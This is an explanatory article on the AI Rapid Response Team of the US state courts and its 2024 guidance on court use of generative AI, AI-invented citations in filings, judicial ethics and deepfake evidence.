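# The AI Rapid Response Team of the US State Courts

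## Who formed the team, and what was it asked to do?

The AI Rapid Response Team was a group of eight senior officials of the US state courts. From December 2023 to August 2024, they worked on how courts should respond to generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Two national associations, the Conference of Chief Justices (CCJ) and the Conference of State Court Administrators (COSCA), created the team. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that does research, consulting and staff work for state courts, supplied the staff. The team could collect information and give advice, but no state or court had to follow it.

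### Who runs the state courts

The federal courts have one national policymaking body, the Judicial Conference, presided over by the Chief Justice of the United States, according to U.S. Courts' *About the Judicial Conference of the United States*. The state courts have no equivalent. Each state runs its own judiciary under its own constitution, and in most states the highest court writes the rules on procedure and lawyers' conduct, sometimes sharing that power with the legislature. For all state courts to have a common rule on AI, each state would have to adopt it separately.

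The states do have places to discuss shared problems. CCJ dates from 1949, when the states' highest judicial officers wanted somewhere to do this (Conference of Chief Justices, 2009). It also makes recommendations, which its members are free to adopt or not. COSCA, the parallel body for the officials who run the court systems day to day, dates from 1955 and has one member for each of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories (Conference of State Court Administrators, *About us*). NCSC acts as secretariat to both (National Center for State Courts, *Associations*), so it handles the research and paperwork whichever conference is nominally in charge.

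In the 1960s, COSCA's forerunner occasionally tried to write policy statements, but usually failed because its members' court systems varied so much, according to a history of COSCA in the collection of the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department. Anyone who hoped to write one AI rule for all the states in 2023 faced the same variety of court systems.

### Why 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Courts usually develop the law on a new technology slowly, one dispute at a time. The Conference of State Court Administrators' *Generative AI and the Future of the Courts* (2024) argued that courts could not wait for good test cases this time, because people and organizations around the world were already using generative AI tools every day.

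The best-known case of AI misuse in court began in New York, where Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in state court in February 2022, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca moved the case to federal court and argued that Mata had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched the reply with ChatGPT, which cited decisions that did not exist. Lawyers and engineers call such false or invented output a hallucination. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023 without looking up any of the decisions.

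The federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, described what followed in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Avianca's lawyers told the court on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed excerpts of the invented opinions, including one attributed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, whose clerk confirmed that it was not authentic. LoDuca and his colleague did not begin to admit the truth until 25 May. On 22 June Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly. The two lawyers also had to write to each judge whose name appeared on one of six fake opinions, the ABA Journal reported in *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

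*Mata v. Avianca* was a federal ruling and bound no state court, but it was still worrying for state courts. The suit began in a state court, and Schwartz told Castel that he had always practiced exclusively in state court. State courts also see many people who represent themselves. COSCA cited a 2015 NCSC study in which at least one side had no lawyer in 72% of family cases and 76% of other civil cases. People without a lawyer may have no way to tell a real precedent from a fake one, and they don't risk losing a law license if they cite a fake one.

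It is less clear that the case showed a need for new rules. Castel found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for research, and he wrote that "existing rules impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys" to ensure their filings are accurate. He punished the lawyers under a federal rule that long predates ChatGPT, and said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted in March what they had done. The case can be read as a warning that courts need AI rules or as evidence that the old ones work, and courts read it both ways. By early 2024, according to Government Technology's *Rapid Response Team Helps State Courts Navigate AI*, some courts wanted rules specifically for generative AI, while others thought their existing rules on certifying accuracy were enough.

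### The eight members

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) announced the team on 13 December 2023 in *Response team will assist courts with AI policy and practice* (2023). Each conference supplied one co-chair. Anna Blackburne-Rigsby was president of CCJ and chief judge of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, the District's highest court. Justin Forkner was chief administrative officer of the Indiana Supreme Court.

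Three other heads of state judiciaries served with Blackburne-Rigsby: Chief Justices Matthew Fader of Maryland, Beth Walker of West Virginia and Michael Boggs of Georgia. Forkner's fellow administrators were Stacey Marz, administrative director of the Alaska Court System; Sara Omundson, administrative director of the courts in Idaho; and Joseph Zayas, chief administrative judge of New York. Shay Cleary, a managing director in NCSC's consulting division, led the staff, which also included Cathy Zacharias, David Sachar, Miguel Trujillo and Andrea Miller of NCSC.

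The December announcement lists only seven members and omits Boggs, the Georgia chief justice. Boggs appears on the team's page at the National Center for State Courts in spring 2024 and in the final list that August. Boggs was most likely appointed late, bringing the team to four chief justices and four administrators. Walker's title changed from chief justice to justice in the August list.

All eight members led courts or court systems, so they could put the team's advice into practice there. It also meant the team had no practicing lawyers, technologists or representatives of litigants.

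The December 2023 announcement establishes that the two conferences had created the team by then, with NCSC's support. Later accounts differ. The State Justice Institute's *Rapid Response Team Releases New Guidance on Implementing AI Technologies* describes the team as a joint project of NCSC and the two conferences. The Indiana Court Times (2025), from the judiciary where Forkner worked, credits NCSC alone and dates the team's founding to 2024.

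### Three versions of the job

Nobody seems to have published a formal charge for the team. The bodies involved described its task three times, and the descriptions do not match. The first was in the December announcement, the second was on the team's own page by spring 2024, and the third was in a COSCA policy paper dated August 2024, which NCSC publicized in October.

| | Announcement, December 2023 | Team's page, spring 2024 | COSCA's paper, August 2024 |
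|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | State court orders, rules and best practices on AI in pleadings | Orders, rules and guidance from state and federal courts | No mention |
| Existing rules | No mention | Consider whether they are adequate | No mention |
| Model rules | Develop them (Forkner's words) | Assess the need for them, or for guidelines | Develop them |
| Subjects of the rules | Disclosure, transparency, accuracy, authenticity, certification | The same five, plus confidentiality | Disclosure of AI use |
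| Other tasks | Examine "immediate issues" of AI in courts | No mention | Recommend policy on ethical use by courts and attorneys, and recommend education |

The team's page is the most detailed of the three. The team would first collect what courts had already ordered or adopted. It would then ask whether existing rules could handle generative AI, and finally whether anyone needed to write model rules, which are standard texts that states can adopt or adapt.

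The team's work covered six subjects. Disclosure and transparency concern whether and how people tell the court that they used AI. Accuracy concerns whether the AI's output is correct, which was the problem in *Mata*. Authenticity concerns whether a document or recording is genuine. Confidentiality concerns what happens to private information typed into an AI tool. Certification means a signed statement to the court, such as one that the filer has checked every citation.

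The row on model rules matters most for judging the team later. In December Forkner said that a shared understanding of the technology "will help us develop model rules for state courts", and Blackburne-Rigsby spoke of creating "model guardrails". By spring the team only had to "assess the need to develop model rules or guidelines". Publishing no model rules would have been a failure by the December statements, but under the spring wording the team could reasonably conclude that each state should review its own rules.

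Forkner's sentence is probably weak evidence of the team's assignment, because it is a co-chair's quotation in a press release, and NCSC's description of the work in the same release covers only collecting and analyzing. But COSCA, one of the two parent bodies, still described model rules as part of the assignment in a paper dated August 2024. The paper's footnote cites the team's web page, so COSCA may have copied an earlier version of that page or paraphrased it loosely. Either way, the two conferences and their team had not settled on one public account of whether the team would produce model rules.

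Some of these descriptions also fit the team's output better than others. The December announcement and the team's page focus on what lawyers and litigants file, but three of the four papers on the page in April 2024 were about courts' own use of AI: how to start, how to judge a vendor's platform, and how to write an internal policy. COSCA's phrase about ethical use "by courts and attorneys" is closer to the team's work.

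### How the team worked

The team was designed to work quickly. Cleary told Government Technology that the members met every two weeks and expected to deliver their final products in the summer of 2024. If they kept that schedule from the announcement until the final guidance, they met at most about 17 times.

They also deliberately kept the subject narrow. The American Bar Association and the National Council of Lawyer Disciplinary Boards were already studying AI in their own fields, and Forkner did not want to repeat their work or take on more than the team could finish in time. COSCA's paper lists several other groups working on AI, including the National Association for Court Management and the Joint Technology Committee, which that association runs with COSCA and NCSC. Marz sat on both that committee and the team. NCSC had also started a forum for court staff who were trying out AI,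 and more than 30 people came to its first session the week before the team's launch.

Forkner advised courts against banning AI, but warned that it was dangerous to embrace the tools before understanding their risks. That outlook affected the drafting of the team's first paper, a set of talking points from February 2024. The paper originally opened with the risks, but Cleary said the members moved that part further down so as not to scare courts off AI altogether.

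The pace of the technology was harder to manage. At almost every meeting, Forkner said, "some part of what we thought two weeks prior is out of date". The team therefore published short papers one at a time and called them interim guidance. Forkner saw the team as starting work that the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) could continue by updating the materials after the members stopped meeting. The team issued seven interim papers, then published a longer document, NCSC's *Guidance for Use of AI and Generative AI in Courts* (2024), on 7 August, about eight months after the launch and on schedule.

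The introduction to that document also mentions an initial survey and a follow-up survey of what states were doing about AI. The team posted the results on NCSC's website but did not include them in the guidance, which lacks both the number of states that responded and the number that had AI rules or policies.

The collection of documents was of more practical use, because a court drafting its first AI policy could work from another state's text. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and the team gathered court papers on AI in an online resource center to give other courts "a starting point", as NCSC's *State Activities* page puts it. By 28 June 2024 the resource center had nine categories. Four held official state material: court orders and rules, court guidelines and policies, statutes and bills, and task forces. The other five covered court decisions, ethics codes, the federal courts,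 international material, and articles from NCSC and elsewhere.

An accompanying map of the United States showed what state courts and the regulators of lawyers were doing about AI, including which state bar associations had set up task forces or issued guidance, Law360 reported in early 2024. Florida's bar had approved ethics guidelines on generative AI that January, and the Illinois Supreme Court had just confirmed that it had its own task force. The National Center for State Courts took over the map's upkeep, as Forkner had hoped, and its *AI in state courts* page still offers an interactive map of court orders, rules, proposed rules and policies.

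## What did the team advise courts about using AI themselves?

The team wanted courts to start using generative AI, first on small tasks with public information, and to have a person check everything the tool produced. It set out this advice in short papers from February 2024 on, then gathered most of it into the August 2024 guidance.

### What the team published

The first six papers share the title *AI and the Courts* (2024) and differ in their subtitles. With the two August documents, the full list is:

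- February 2024: *Talking Points*, an overview of possible court uses and known errors
- March 2024: *Getting Started*, on first experiments
- March 2024: *Platform Considerations*, on contracts and data
- April 2024: *Developing an Internal AI Use Policy*
- May 2024: *Judicial and Legal Ethics Issues*
- June 2024: *Digital Evidence and Deepfakes in the Age of AI*
- August 2024: *Preparing Your Court for AI* (2024), a sheet of eight steps
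- 7 August 2024: *Guidance for Use of AI and Generative AI in Courts*, the longer document

The team counted seven interim papers in its August guidance, but the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) used the words "interim guidance" for only six in its list of the team's publications. The seventh is almost certainly the eight-step sheet, which has "Interim Guidance" in its heading. NCSC promoted the sheet on 28 August, in *New guidance, resources assist courts planning for GenAI* (2024), as an infographic to go with the longer document. The ethics paper is dated May 2024 both on its first page and in NCSC's list.

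The August guidance is mostly a compilation, and its passages on policies, contracts and first experiments follow the spring papers closely, often word for word. The team added definitions, advice on choosing between "open" and "closed" models, and a list of tasks that AI tools can do acceptably, such as writing first drafts and finding specific information in large amounts of data.

### Before anyone uses a tool

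The team advised courts to begin by forming a working group. The April policy paper recommends including court leaders, lawyers, technology staff and people who know the court's daily business, and the eight-step sheet adds judges and members with "diverse ethical perspectives". The team did not suggest including anyone from outside the court, but a year later NCSC recommended community representatives and outside experts in *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025). The team advised the group to start with a problem the court has, ask whether AI would help, and list the risks. In April the team named hallucinations, data security and staff worries about losing their jobs as risks, and by August it had added bias and copyright infringement.

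The group's main product is an internal policy on how judges and staff may use AI. The April paper proposed that it cover:

- its purpose and scope, including which people and technologies it applies to, and whether AI tools may train on court data
- acceptable uses, with Kentucky's and Utah's policies as examples
- prohibited uses, such as those that might disclose confidential information or endanger the court's network
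- a rule that staff handle personal information only as far as authorized work requires
- the data protection laws that apply, and the security measures staff must follow
- ways to keep AI output free of bias and discrimination
- when to update and patch AI tools
- how the court will monitor compliance and respond to violations

The list has no rule that someone must check AI output for accuracy, although that was the team's main safeguard elsewhere, and no guidance on when the court should disclose that it used AI. The TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium, a joint project of the Thomson Reuters Institute and NCSC, later filled these gaps. Its *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) suggests that policies set the level of review for each use, say when people must disclose AI use, and explain what to do if private information leaks.

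Next, the court has to read the contract. *Platform Considerations* is the most useful of the papers on this because it gives specific privacy questions that a vendor can answer. Can other users, the vendor or anyone else see what staff type in or what the tool produces? How does the vendor store that text? Will the vendor use it to train the model? Staff also need to know who in the court has authority to accept a tool's terms, since a clerk who clicks "I agree" may be accepting them on the court's behalf. The team warned that companies such as Zoom and Adobe might add AI to products that courts already used and change the terms, so courts need to keep reviewing them after purchase.

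### From first tasks to pilot projects

The team advised courts to start with tasks that use only public or nonconfidential information and produce output that staff can easily check. Its examples in August included drafting internal messages, training plans, committee agendas and press releases about public events. It also advised courts to try internal tasks before anything that the public will see.

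The team listed drafting performance evaluations as low risk, provided that staff leave out identifying details. This example fits the team's own test badly, since an evaluation's contents are not public. An evaluation can also affect someone's job, but the test covers how private the information is and how easy the output is to check, not how much harm a mistake could do.

A person who knows the subject should then review every output before anyone relies on it. The team called this keeping a human in the loop, and told reviewers to assume that the output contains errors and probably bias. Once staff are "more comfortable" with a tool and its reliability, the court can consider checking only a sample. The team called this second stage "human on the loop" in March, and dropped the phrase but kept the idea in August.

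The team advised courts to leave harder work until last, such as extracting data from documents, answering the public's questions with chatbots, and drafting orders automatically. It wanted courts to test each of these in a pilot project, where they could measure benefits and risks in a controlled setting, and to share the results with other courts.

The eight-step sheet condenses the advice into two lists, which mostly mirror each other:

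| Do | Do not |
|---|---|
| Start small | Prohibit any use of AI technologies |
| Start with public or nonconfidential data | Use confidential or sensitive data without assurance that it is protected |
| Have lawyers review the terms and conditions, and IT and cybersecurity staff review the tools | Skip the legal and cybersecurity reviews |
| Keep humans in the loop until the court has tested and understood the tool, then continue quality checks | Remove humans from the loop too soon |
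| Share successes and failures within the organization | Keep successes and failures from the organization |
| | Allow unchecked use of free or public AI tools |

The team's advice, "do not prohibit any use", was advice against a complete ban on AI, which Forkner also gave in public. The team cannot have meant that courts should allow every use, because it told them in its April paper to list prohibited uses. It probably reasoned that staff can use free chatbots on their own phones, so a ban may lead them to hide their use, but it offered no evidence on how bans work in practice.

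### A published opinion and a sealed file

A clerk who wants a chatbot to summarize a published opinion of the state supreme court would check that the court's policy allows the tool and that someone with authority has accepted its terms. Because the opinion is public, little harm follows if the chatbot company keeps a copy. The August guidance lists this task as a low-risk example but counts it as outward-facing, so a court new to the tool should first write summaries for its own staff. Someone who knows the law would then compare the summary with the opinion, looking for a misstated holding, an invented quotation, or a dissent presented as the majority's view. If the summaries keep proving accurate, the court can consider moving to spot checks.

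Now suppose the clerk wants the same chatbot to summarize a sealed juvenile file. The file fails the first test because it is confidential, so the team says the clerk should not enter it into a free public chatbot. Reviewing the summary carefully would not help, because the court would have already disclosed the file by entering it. Removing the child's name might not be enough either, since a school, a date and a few family details can identify a child.

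The answer is less clear if the court pays for a tool whose vendor promises to keep the data private. The eight-step sheet permits confidential data with "assurance" of protection, but the team never said what counts. In *Platform Considerations*, it wrote only that the answer depends on how sensitive the data is and how the vendor developed the tool. A cautious court could follow all of the team's advice and still refuse to put a sealed record into the tool. To go ahead, the court would have to settle whether state law lets a vendor hold the record at all, which of the vendor's employees could read it, and when the vendor would delete it. The person checking the summary would also need permission to read the file.

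### Why "open" and "closed" are poor labels

In August the team offered courts a shortcut for such decisions by dividing AI models into open ones, which should never receive confidential information, and closed ones, which protect it. The warning about open models was sensible for a clerk using a free chatbot in 2024, but the team's definitions do not work.

The August guidance defines an open model as one that is "publicly accessible which anyone can modify", with openly shared source code. Eleven pages later, it lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as open models. Those products are easy to access, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft keep the models behind them proprietary, so the public cannot modify them. AI developers generally call a model open when its maker publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that others can download, run and change the model.

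The team had confused the question of who may modify a model with the question of who can see what its users type. Who can see that text depends on where the model runs and what the operator has agreed to do with the text. An online chatbot sends each prompt to a company's computers, which generate the reply. The company may store the prompt, let employees read it, or use it to train a new model. Training carries a further risk because, as the TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium noted, language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word. But a company can answer a prompt without training on it, and a contract can forbid the training.

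| Arrangement | Where the prompt goes | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Free account with a proprietary chatbot | The company's computers | The public terms of use and the user's settings |
| Same chatbot under a negotiated contract | The company's computers | Contract limits on access, storage and training |
| Openly released model that an outside company runs | That company's computers | That company's terms |
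| Openly released model on the court's own computers | Nowhere outside the court | The court's own security |

The last arrangement can be the most private of the four because no outside company receives the file. But the model still counts as open under the team's definition, so the court should never give it confidential data. A court would make the opposite and more dangerous mistake if it trusted a product because the vendor calls it closed, without asking whether the vendor keeps the prompts.

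The guidance also defines closed models a second way, as those "created using specified datasets", and infers that they are typically more secure. But the data used to build a model does not determine who can read the prompts that users later type into it. Closed systems can also be inaccurate. The guidance cites a Stanford preprint that found errors in the AI research tools of Westlaw and Lexis, the two big legal databases, both of which the team classed as closed.

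The team partly recognized the problem. It noted that a tool's terms may rule out keeping users' information, and advised staff to turn off chat history where possible. *Platform Considerations*, published in March, had already provided a better test. Instead of the labels, it uses questions about access, storage and training, which courts could use to sort all four arrangements correctly. The May ethics paper warned about "open" systems, and the August guidance added the "closed" label, which left courts with both tests in one document.

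Other legal bodies have asked questions closer to the March questions. The New Jersey State Bar Association (2025) told lawyers to document how an AI tool transmits, uses and stores client data before deciding whether it suits a task. Arizona's courts, in a rule adopted in October 2024, distinguished "sequestered" from "non-sequestered" systems, according to NCSC's *AI Readiness*. In February 2025, the TRI/NCSC consortium referred to "public GenAI tools" instead of open models, and advised courts to make sure vendors do not train on sensitive information. The definitions in *AI Readiness* omit "open" and "closed", though three of the team's members helped write that guide.

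### What changed between March and August

The team also revised its view of safe first tasks. *Getting Started* included using a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini to "conduct basic legal research" among its low-risk examples. Using ChatGPT for legal research had led to the fines in *Mata* nine months earlier, and the team's *Talking Points* had mentioned the incident in February. In August the team changed the phrase to "conducting basic research".

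The team did not explain the edit, but the August guidance warns elsewhere that most generative AI platforms "are not designed to provide legal authority", which may be the reason. Removing one word was a weak correction, because a clerk could easily think that basic research includes looking up a case, and the guidance does not tell courts that had followed the March paper to stop. The consortium was clearer in February 2025, when it classed legal research as moderate risk even on a reliable platform and required a person to verify the citations.

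Other edits made the advice safer. In March the team had suggested public data "such as in the area of civil cases", although civil files can contain medical and financial records. In August it removed that suggestion and added the condition that staff can easily verify the output. The August version also puts permission and the terms of use before the first task, whereas *Getting Started* told courts to choose tasks first and make sure they had permission later.

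### Does checking every output still work in 2026?

Checking every output still suits a tool that drafts one document at a time for a person to approve. The team's advice to move later to spot checks is harder to defend, because the move depends largely on how comfortable staff feel. The team did not say how many documents to sample, what error rate is acceptable, or when a court should go back to checking everything.

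Checking a small sample of a tool's work can miss serious mistakes. Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake in one document out of every hundred. A supervisor who checks 50 documents at random has about a 60% chance of finding no mistakes. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the supervisor would need to check about 300. The Superior Court of Orange County, California, handles roughly 500,000 cases a year, according to *AI Readiness*. If the tool drafted one document per case there, about 5,000 documents a year would contain a serious mistake.

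People also grow more comfortable with an AI tool as they use it, whether or not it is reliable. The consortium warned in February 2025 that people tend to trust polished AI text too much. More accurate tools may make this worse, because a reviewer who has not seen an error for months is likely to read less carefully.

The TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium's *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) ties the amount of checking to the harm a mistake could cause. General supervision is enough for minimal-risk work such as a first draft of an email. Legal research needs a person to verify the content, and drafting a judicial opinion needs even closer review, however long the court has used the tool. Some decisions, such as whether to jail someone, should never be automated, even with a human in the loop. The consortium also ruled out AI where a first draft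 might improperly influence the judge's decision, "even if subconsciously". Review would not prevent this, because the judge has to read the draft to review it.

This is a better rule than the team's, but both assume that a tool produces something for a person to review. That assumption is weaker for agentic AI, which NCSC defines as a system that can pursue a goal through many steps with limited supervision. An agent might open a case file, update the docket and send a notice before a clerk sees its final report. A court using an agent needs to limit which records the agent can open and require a person's approval before any step that is hard to undo.

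Connected tools also complicate the advice about confidential data. The team assumed that a clerk would type or paste information into a chatbot. In August 2025 the consortium warned that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI tools to data sources, raises the risk of a privacy breach. Through such a link, a tool could retrieve the sealed juvenile file without the clerk pasting it in.

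Courts also need to measure a tool's errors before they rely on it and keep measuring afterward. The consortium recommends test questions with answers that several legal professionals have checked, and fixed limits on how often a tool may hallucinate. Siva Appavoo, who manages IT programs for New Jersey's courts, told Thomson Reuters that the hard part starts after launch, when staff must keep watching for changes in the data or the model. The team similarly advised courts to run pilots, but presented them as a step toward advanced tasks, not as a condition for reducing human review.

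Testing of this kind is expensive for a single court. The consortium used to run a sandbox where courts could safely try AI tools, but has closed it because courts were becoming "more comfortable and confident", according to *NCSC's ongoing commitment to helping courts navigate AI*. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) argue that judges still lack good options and need a secure sandbox, controlled by the judiciary, for testing the most advanced models. Ho and Martin seem to have the better case, since confidence among court staff doesn't show how often the tools are wrong.

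## What did it say about court filings, evidence and judges' ethics?

The team never told courts to adopt a particular rule on AI in filings or evidence, and it never published the model rules Forkner had spoken of. Its early papers raised the possibility of new rules, but by August 2024 it had softened that wording and left each court to review its existing rules. This was reasonable for filings, where old duties already cover most of the misconduct. On evidence, the team recognized that people without lawyers cannot easily challenge a fake recording, but it offered no solution to this hard problem.

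### A new rule for filings, or the old duties?

A court worried about invented citations can adopt a rule on AI, such as a requirement to disclose its use or certify that its output was checked. Or it can rely on duties that apply to every filing. Lawyers must be competent and must not mislead the court, and in most courts whoever signs a filing vouches for it. Castel relied on the signer's duty when he fined the lawyers in *Mata*.

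The main advantage of an AI rule is that it gives clear notice, especially to people without lawyers, who may never have read the rule on signatures. Defining AI is the main difficulty. The team noted in the National Center for State Courts' August guidance that the term covers spell check and predictive typing as well as tools that write whole documents. A duty to disclose any use of AI, defined that broadly, would apply to nearly every filing. A rule limited to generative AI would still cover a careful lawyer who used the AI search in Westlaw or Lexis, and the judge could not tell from the disclosure whether the citations were real.

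In its February 2024 talking points, published through the National Center for State Courts, the team wrote that courts "may need to adopt rules" requiring people to verify AI-generated content before filing it, "or make clear that the current rules apply". In August it wrote that courts "should review their rules" to see whether they were sufficient or needed changes to clarify what courts expect. Both documents left open whether new rules were needed, but the August advice was vaguer because it no longer mentioned verification as something a new rule might require.

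The team's eight publications contain no model rule and no assessment of whether one was needed.

Courts have since taken different approaches. The law firm Ropes & Gray indexes AI orders, rules and decisions from state and federal courts in *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*. In July 2026 the index listed 161 that require disclosure or verification, 402 that suggest caution and only 5 that prohibit AI. Some judges see no need for special orders. According to the law firm Baker Botts, Judge Leonie Brinkema said in June 2026 that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, did not plan to issue any, but that lawyers who cite nonexistent cases should expect sanctions.

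Neither approach has ended the problem. In February 2026, in CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*, staff of NCSC and CivAI, a group that demonstrates the risks of AI, reported more than 350 documented US cases in which self-represented litigants had used AI-invented citations or quotations, and more than 200 involving legal professionals. These counts include only the cases that someone caught, and they do not show which kind of rule works better. Still, most of the known offenders are not lawyers, so a reminder of lawyers' duties will not reach them. A court could add a sentence to its filing forms telling filers to check that every case they cite exists and supports their point. Because this would apply whatever tool they used, the court would not need to define AI.

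### Can a judge recognize AI writing?

The August guidance also lists signs that someone used generative AI to write a document:

- unfamiliar cases that nobody can find, or citations in odd formats
- text that sounds impressive but contains a lot of filler
- repeated words, phrases or sentence structures
- general statements with few facts or figures
- no relevant recent cases
- idioms that seem slightly wrong

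The first sign is the most useful, because a clerk can look up the citation, and an invented case is a problem whether a person or an AI wrote the brief. The sign about recent cases is the most outdated. The team reasoned that a model has no information newer than its training data, but many current tools can search for new decisions. The other signs also appear in ordinary bad writing. Lawyers who work from templates can repeat themselves, and people writing in a second language can misuse idioms.

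Research on detecting AI text partly supports both sides. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found in 2023 that detection software wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. But in 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer tested people who often used AI for writing, and a majority vote of five of them classified 299 of 300 articles correctly, so experienced readers can learn to recognize the style. A single judge reading a brief that a lawyer has edited has a harder task. Because a wrong guess could damage an honest litigant's credibility, checking the brief's citations is safer than guessing whether AI wrote it.

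On errors in Westlaw's and Lexis's research products, the team cited a 2024 preprint by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale. The researchers put more than 200 legal questions to the products and graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis's tool hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's on about 33%. Some questions deliberately contained false premises, so these are not error rates for everyday research, and both products have changed since. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that several AI tools had answered legal research questions more accurately than lawyers, though Westlaw's and Lexis's tools were not among them.

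The definition in the Stanford study still matters for courts. These products search a database of real documents before they answer, so a citation may lead to a real case that does not support the claim. Someone has to read the case to catch that error, because confirming that it exists is not enough.

### What judges' conduct rules require

The team's ethics paper, the National Center for State Courts' *AI & the courts*, applies the American Bar Association's model codes for judges and lawyers, which states adapt to write their own rules. It covers the judicial rules one by one, usually in a few sentences each.

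On competence, the team first wrote that judges have an obligation to keep current with technology, and that judges and lawyers "must" do six things, including learning to write better prompts. In August it wrote that competence "could include" keeping current, and changed "must" to "should". The softer version is more sensible, because a judge who never uses a chatbot can be competent without knowing how to prompt one. That judge still needs to know that citations and recordings can be fake.

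The confidentiality rule applies when a judge or clerk enters a draft opinion into a tool that may keep it or train on it. The rules on impartiality and bias apply when a tool's biased output influences a decision, even if the judge has no prejudice. They are also relevant when a court uses AI to screen applicants for clerk jobs. Judges must also supervise their staff, so a judge who avoids AI still needs to know whether their law clerks use it.

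Judges generally may not consider communications about a case made without the parties present, or investigate its facts on their own. The team argued in the paper that AI output "could arguably be viewed" as information from outside the case. If a judge asks a chatbot which side has the better argument, the chatbot may give reasons that neither side has had a chance to answer.

This argument is weak when the judge asks only about the law. The ban on investigation concerns facts, and judges already read treatises and search legal databases without telling the parties. They may also discuss cases with their law clerks. If a chatbot is more like a treatise or a clerk than an outsider with an opinion, consulting it breaks no rule. The team's first version tried to distinguish AI from these sources by saying that many of its results have "built-in biases" and do not merely summarize case law,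 but treatises and clerks have biases too. In August the team removed that sentence and added that the argument applies "under certain circumstances", without saying which.

The argument is much stronger for questions of fact than for questions of law. If a judge asks a chatbot how long black mold takes to grow in a bathroom, and uses the answer to decide whether a landlord is lying, the judge has gathered evidence that neither side could challenge. A tool that searches the web makes this easier to do by accident, because a question about the law on rental deposits could bring up a news story about the landlord. The team would have helped judges more by separating questions of law from questions of fact.

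The August guidance also drops most of the advice to lawyers. The ethics paper had covered fees, supervision within law firms, and the idea that an AI tool might count as a nonlawyer assistant whom the lawyer must oversee. The August guidance has only one sentence on lawyers' duty of candor, plus some shared advice on competence and confidentiality.

### Enhanced recordings

The team distinguished AI-enhanced recordings from deepfakes because courts could easily confuse the two. An enhanced recording is real footage that someone has run through AI software to make it clearer. A deepfake depicts something that did not happen, or alters a real recording so that it misleads. With an enhanced video, both sides may accept that the original footage is real and argue only about what the software changed.

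The team's example of enhanced evidence was *State v. Puloka*, a criminal trial in Washington State in which the defense offered cellphone video that it had enhanced with AI. An expert testified that the software had added about sixteen times as many pixels as the original images contained, using a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed. The court excluded the video in 2024, finding that the AI method "created false image detail" and that forensic video experts did not accept the process.

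In *Puloka*, the tool added pixels, and nobody could show how it had produced the new detail, which might have been plausible but made up. Ordinary software also adds pixels when it enlarges a picture, but an expert can repeat and explain that process. One trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and another judge could admit an enhanced video if experts had tested the method.

### Deepfakes

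For deepfakes, the team relied on a 2021 experiment in which Nils Köbis and colleagues asked 210 people to judge whether video clips were real. The participants could not reliably tell, tended to mistake fakes for real videos, and overestimated their own skill. Neither warnings about deepfakes nor money for correct answers helped. The fakes were cruder than today's, so people would probably do worse now if they had only the video. But courts have other evidence, such as testimony and phone records, and the experiment did not test how much that helps.

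The team also repeated a claim that jurors who hear testimony along with video are "650% more likely to retain the information" than jurors who only hear it. It took the number from a 2023 law review article by Rebecca Delfino, who was citing other people's studies. The team should have been suspicious of the number, because "650% more likely" means seven and a half times as likely. Even if the jurors with video remembered everything, the others could have remembered only about 13%. The figure probably comes from an old claim in guides for trial lawyers that people retain 10% of what they hear and 65% of what they both hear and see. Even if that claim were true, the increase would be 550%, not 650%. Courts should not use the figure, though video may well have a strong effect on jurors.

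The team became more cautious about the evidence rules over the summer of 2024. In June, it wrote in the National Center for State Courts' paper on deepfakes that laws and rules on deepfakes "lag behind the technology". In the August version, it wrote only that courts "may eventually conclude" this, and it dropped a warning that courts might routinely need experts and trials might take longer if deepfakes became ubiquitous. It gave no reason for the changes. In both versions, it advised judges to settle disputes over deepfakes before trial and away from the jury where possible.

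The team's best point about evidence appears in both versions. Courts normally rely on each party to challenge the other's evidence, but this "may be unrealistic" when people have no lawyers. The team suggested that courts might have to reconsider who decides whether evidence is authentic, especially if reliable detection tools appear. Such tools have not appeared. CivAI and NCSC staff wrote in 2026 that detection tools often fail on real-world fakes, and OpenAI warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfakes, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

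### A disputed voicemail in an eviction case

In a hypothetical case, a landlord wants to evict a tenant for letting a relative move in. He plays a voicemail in which she seems to admit it. The tenant has no lawyer, and she says she never left the message and that he must have made it with AI.

To authenticate the voicemail under the usual standard, the landlord needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is real. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, is working on a stricter test for suspected deepfakes, Rule 901(c). The rule would not bind state courts, but states often borrow from the federal rules.

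| | Usual standard | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant only says "that's a deepfake" | The landlord must still meet the low standard | The same, because a bare claim does not trigger the new test |
| The tenant offers evidence that could convince a reasonable person that AI fabricated it | The landlord must still meet the low standard | The landlord must prove that it is more likely real than not |
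| The landlord testifies that he knows her voice | Usually enough | Usually not enough once the tenant has offered such evidence |
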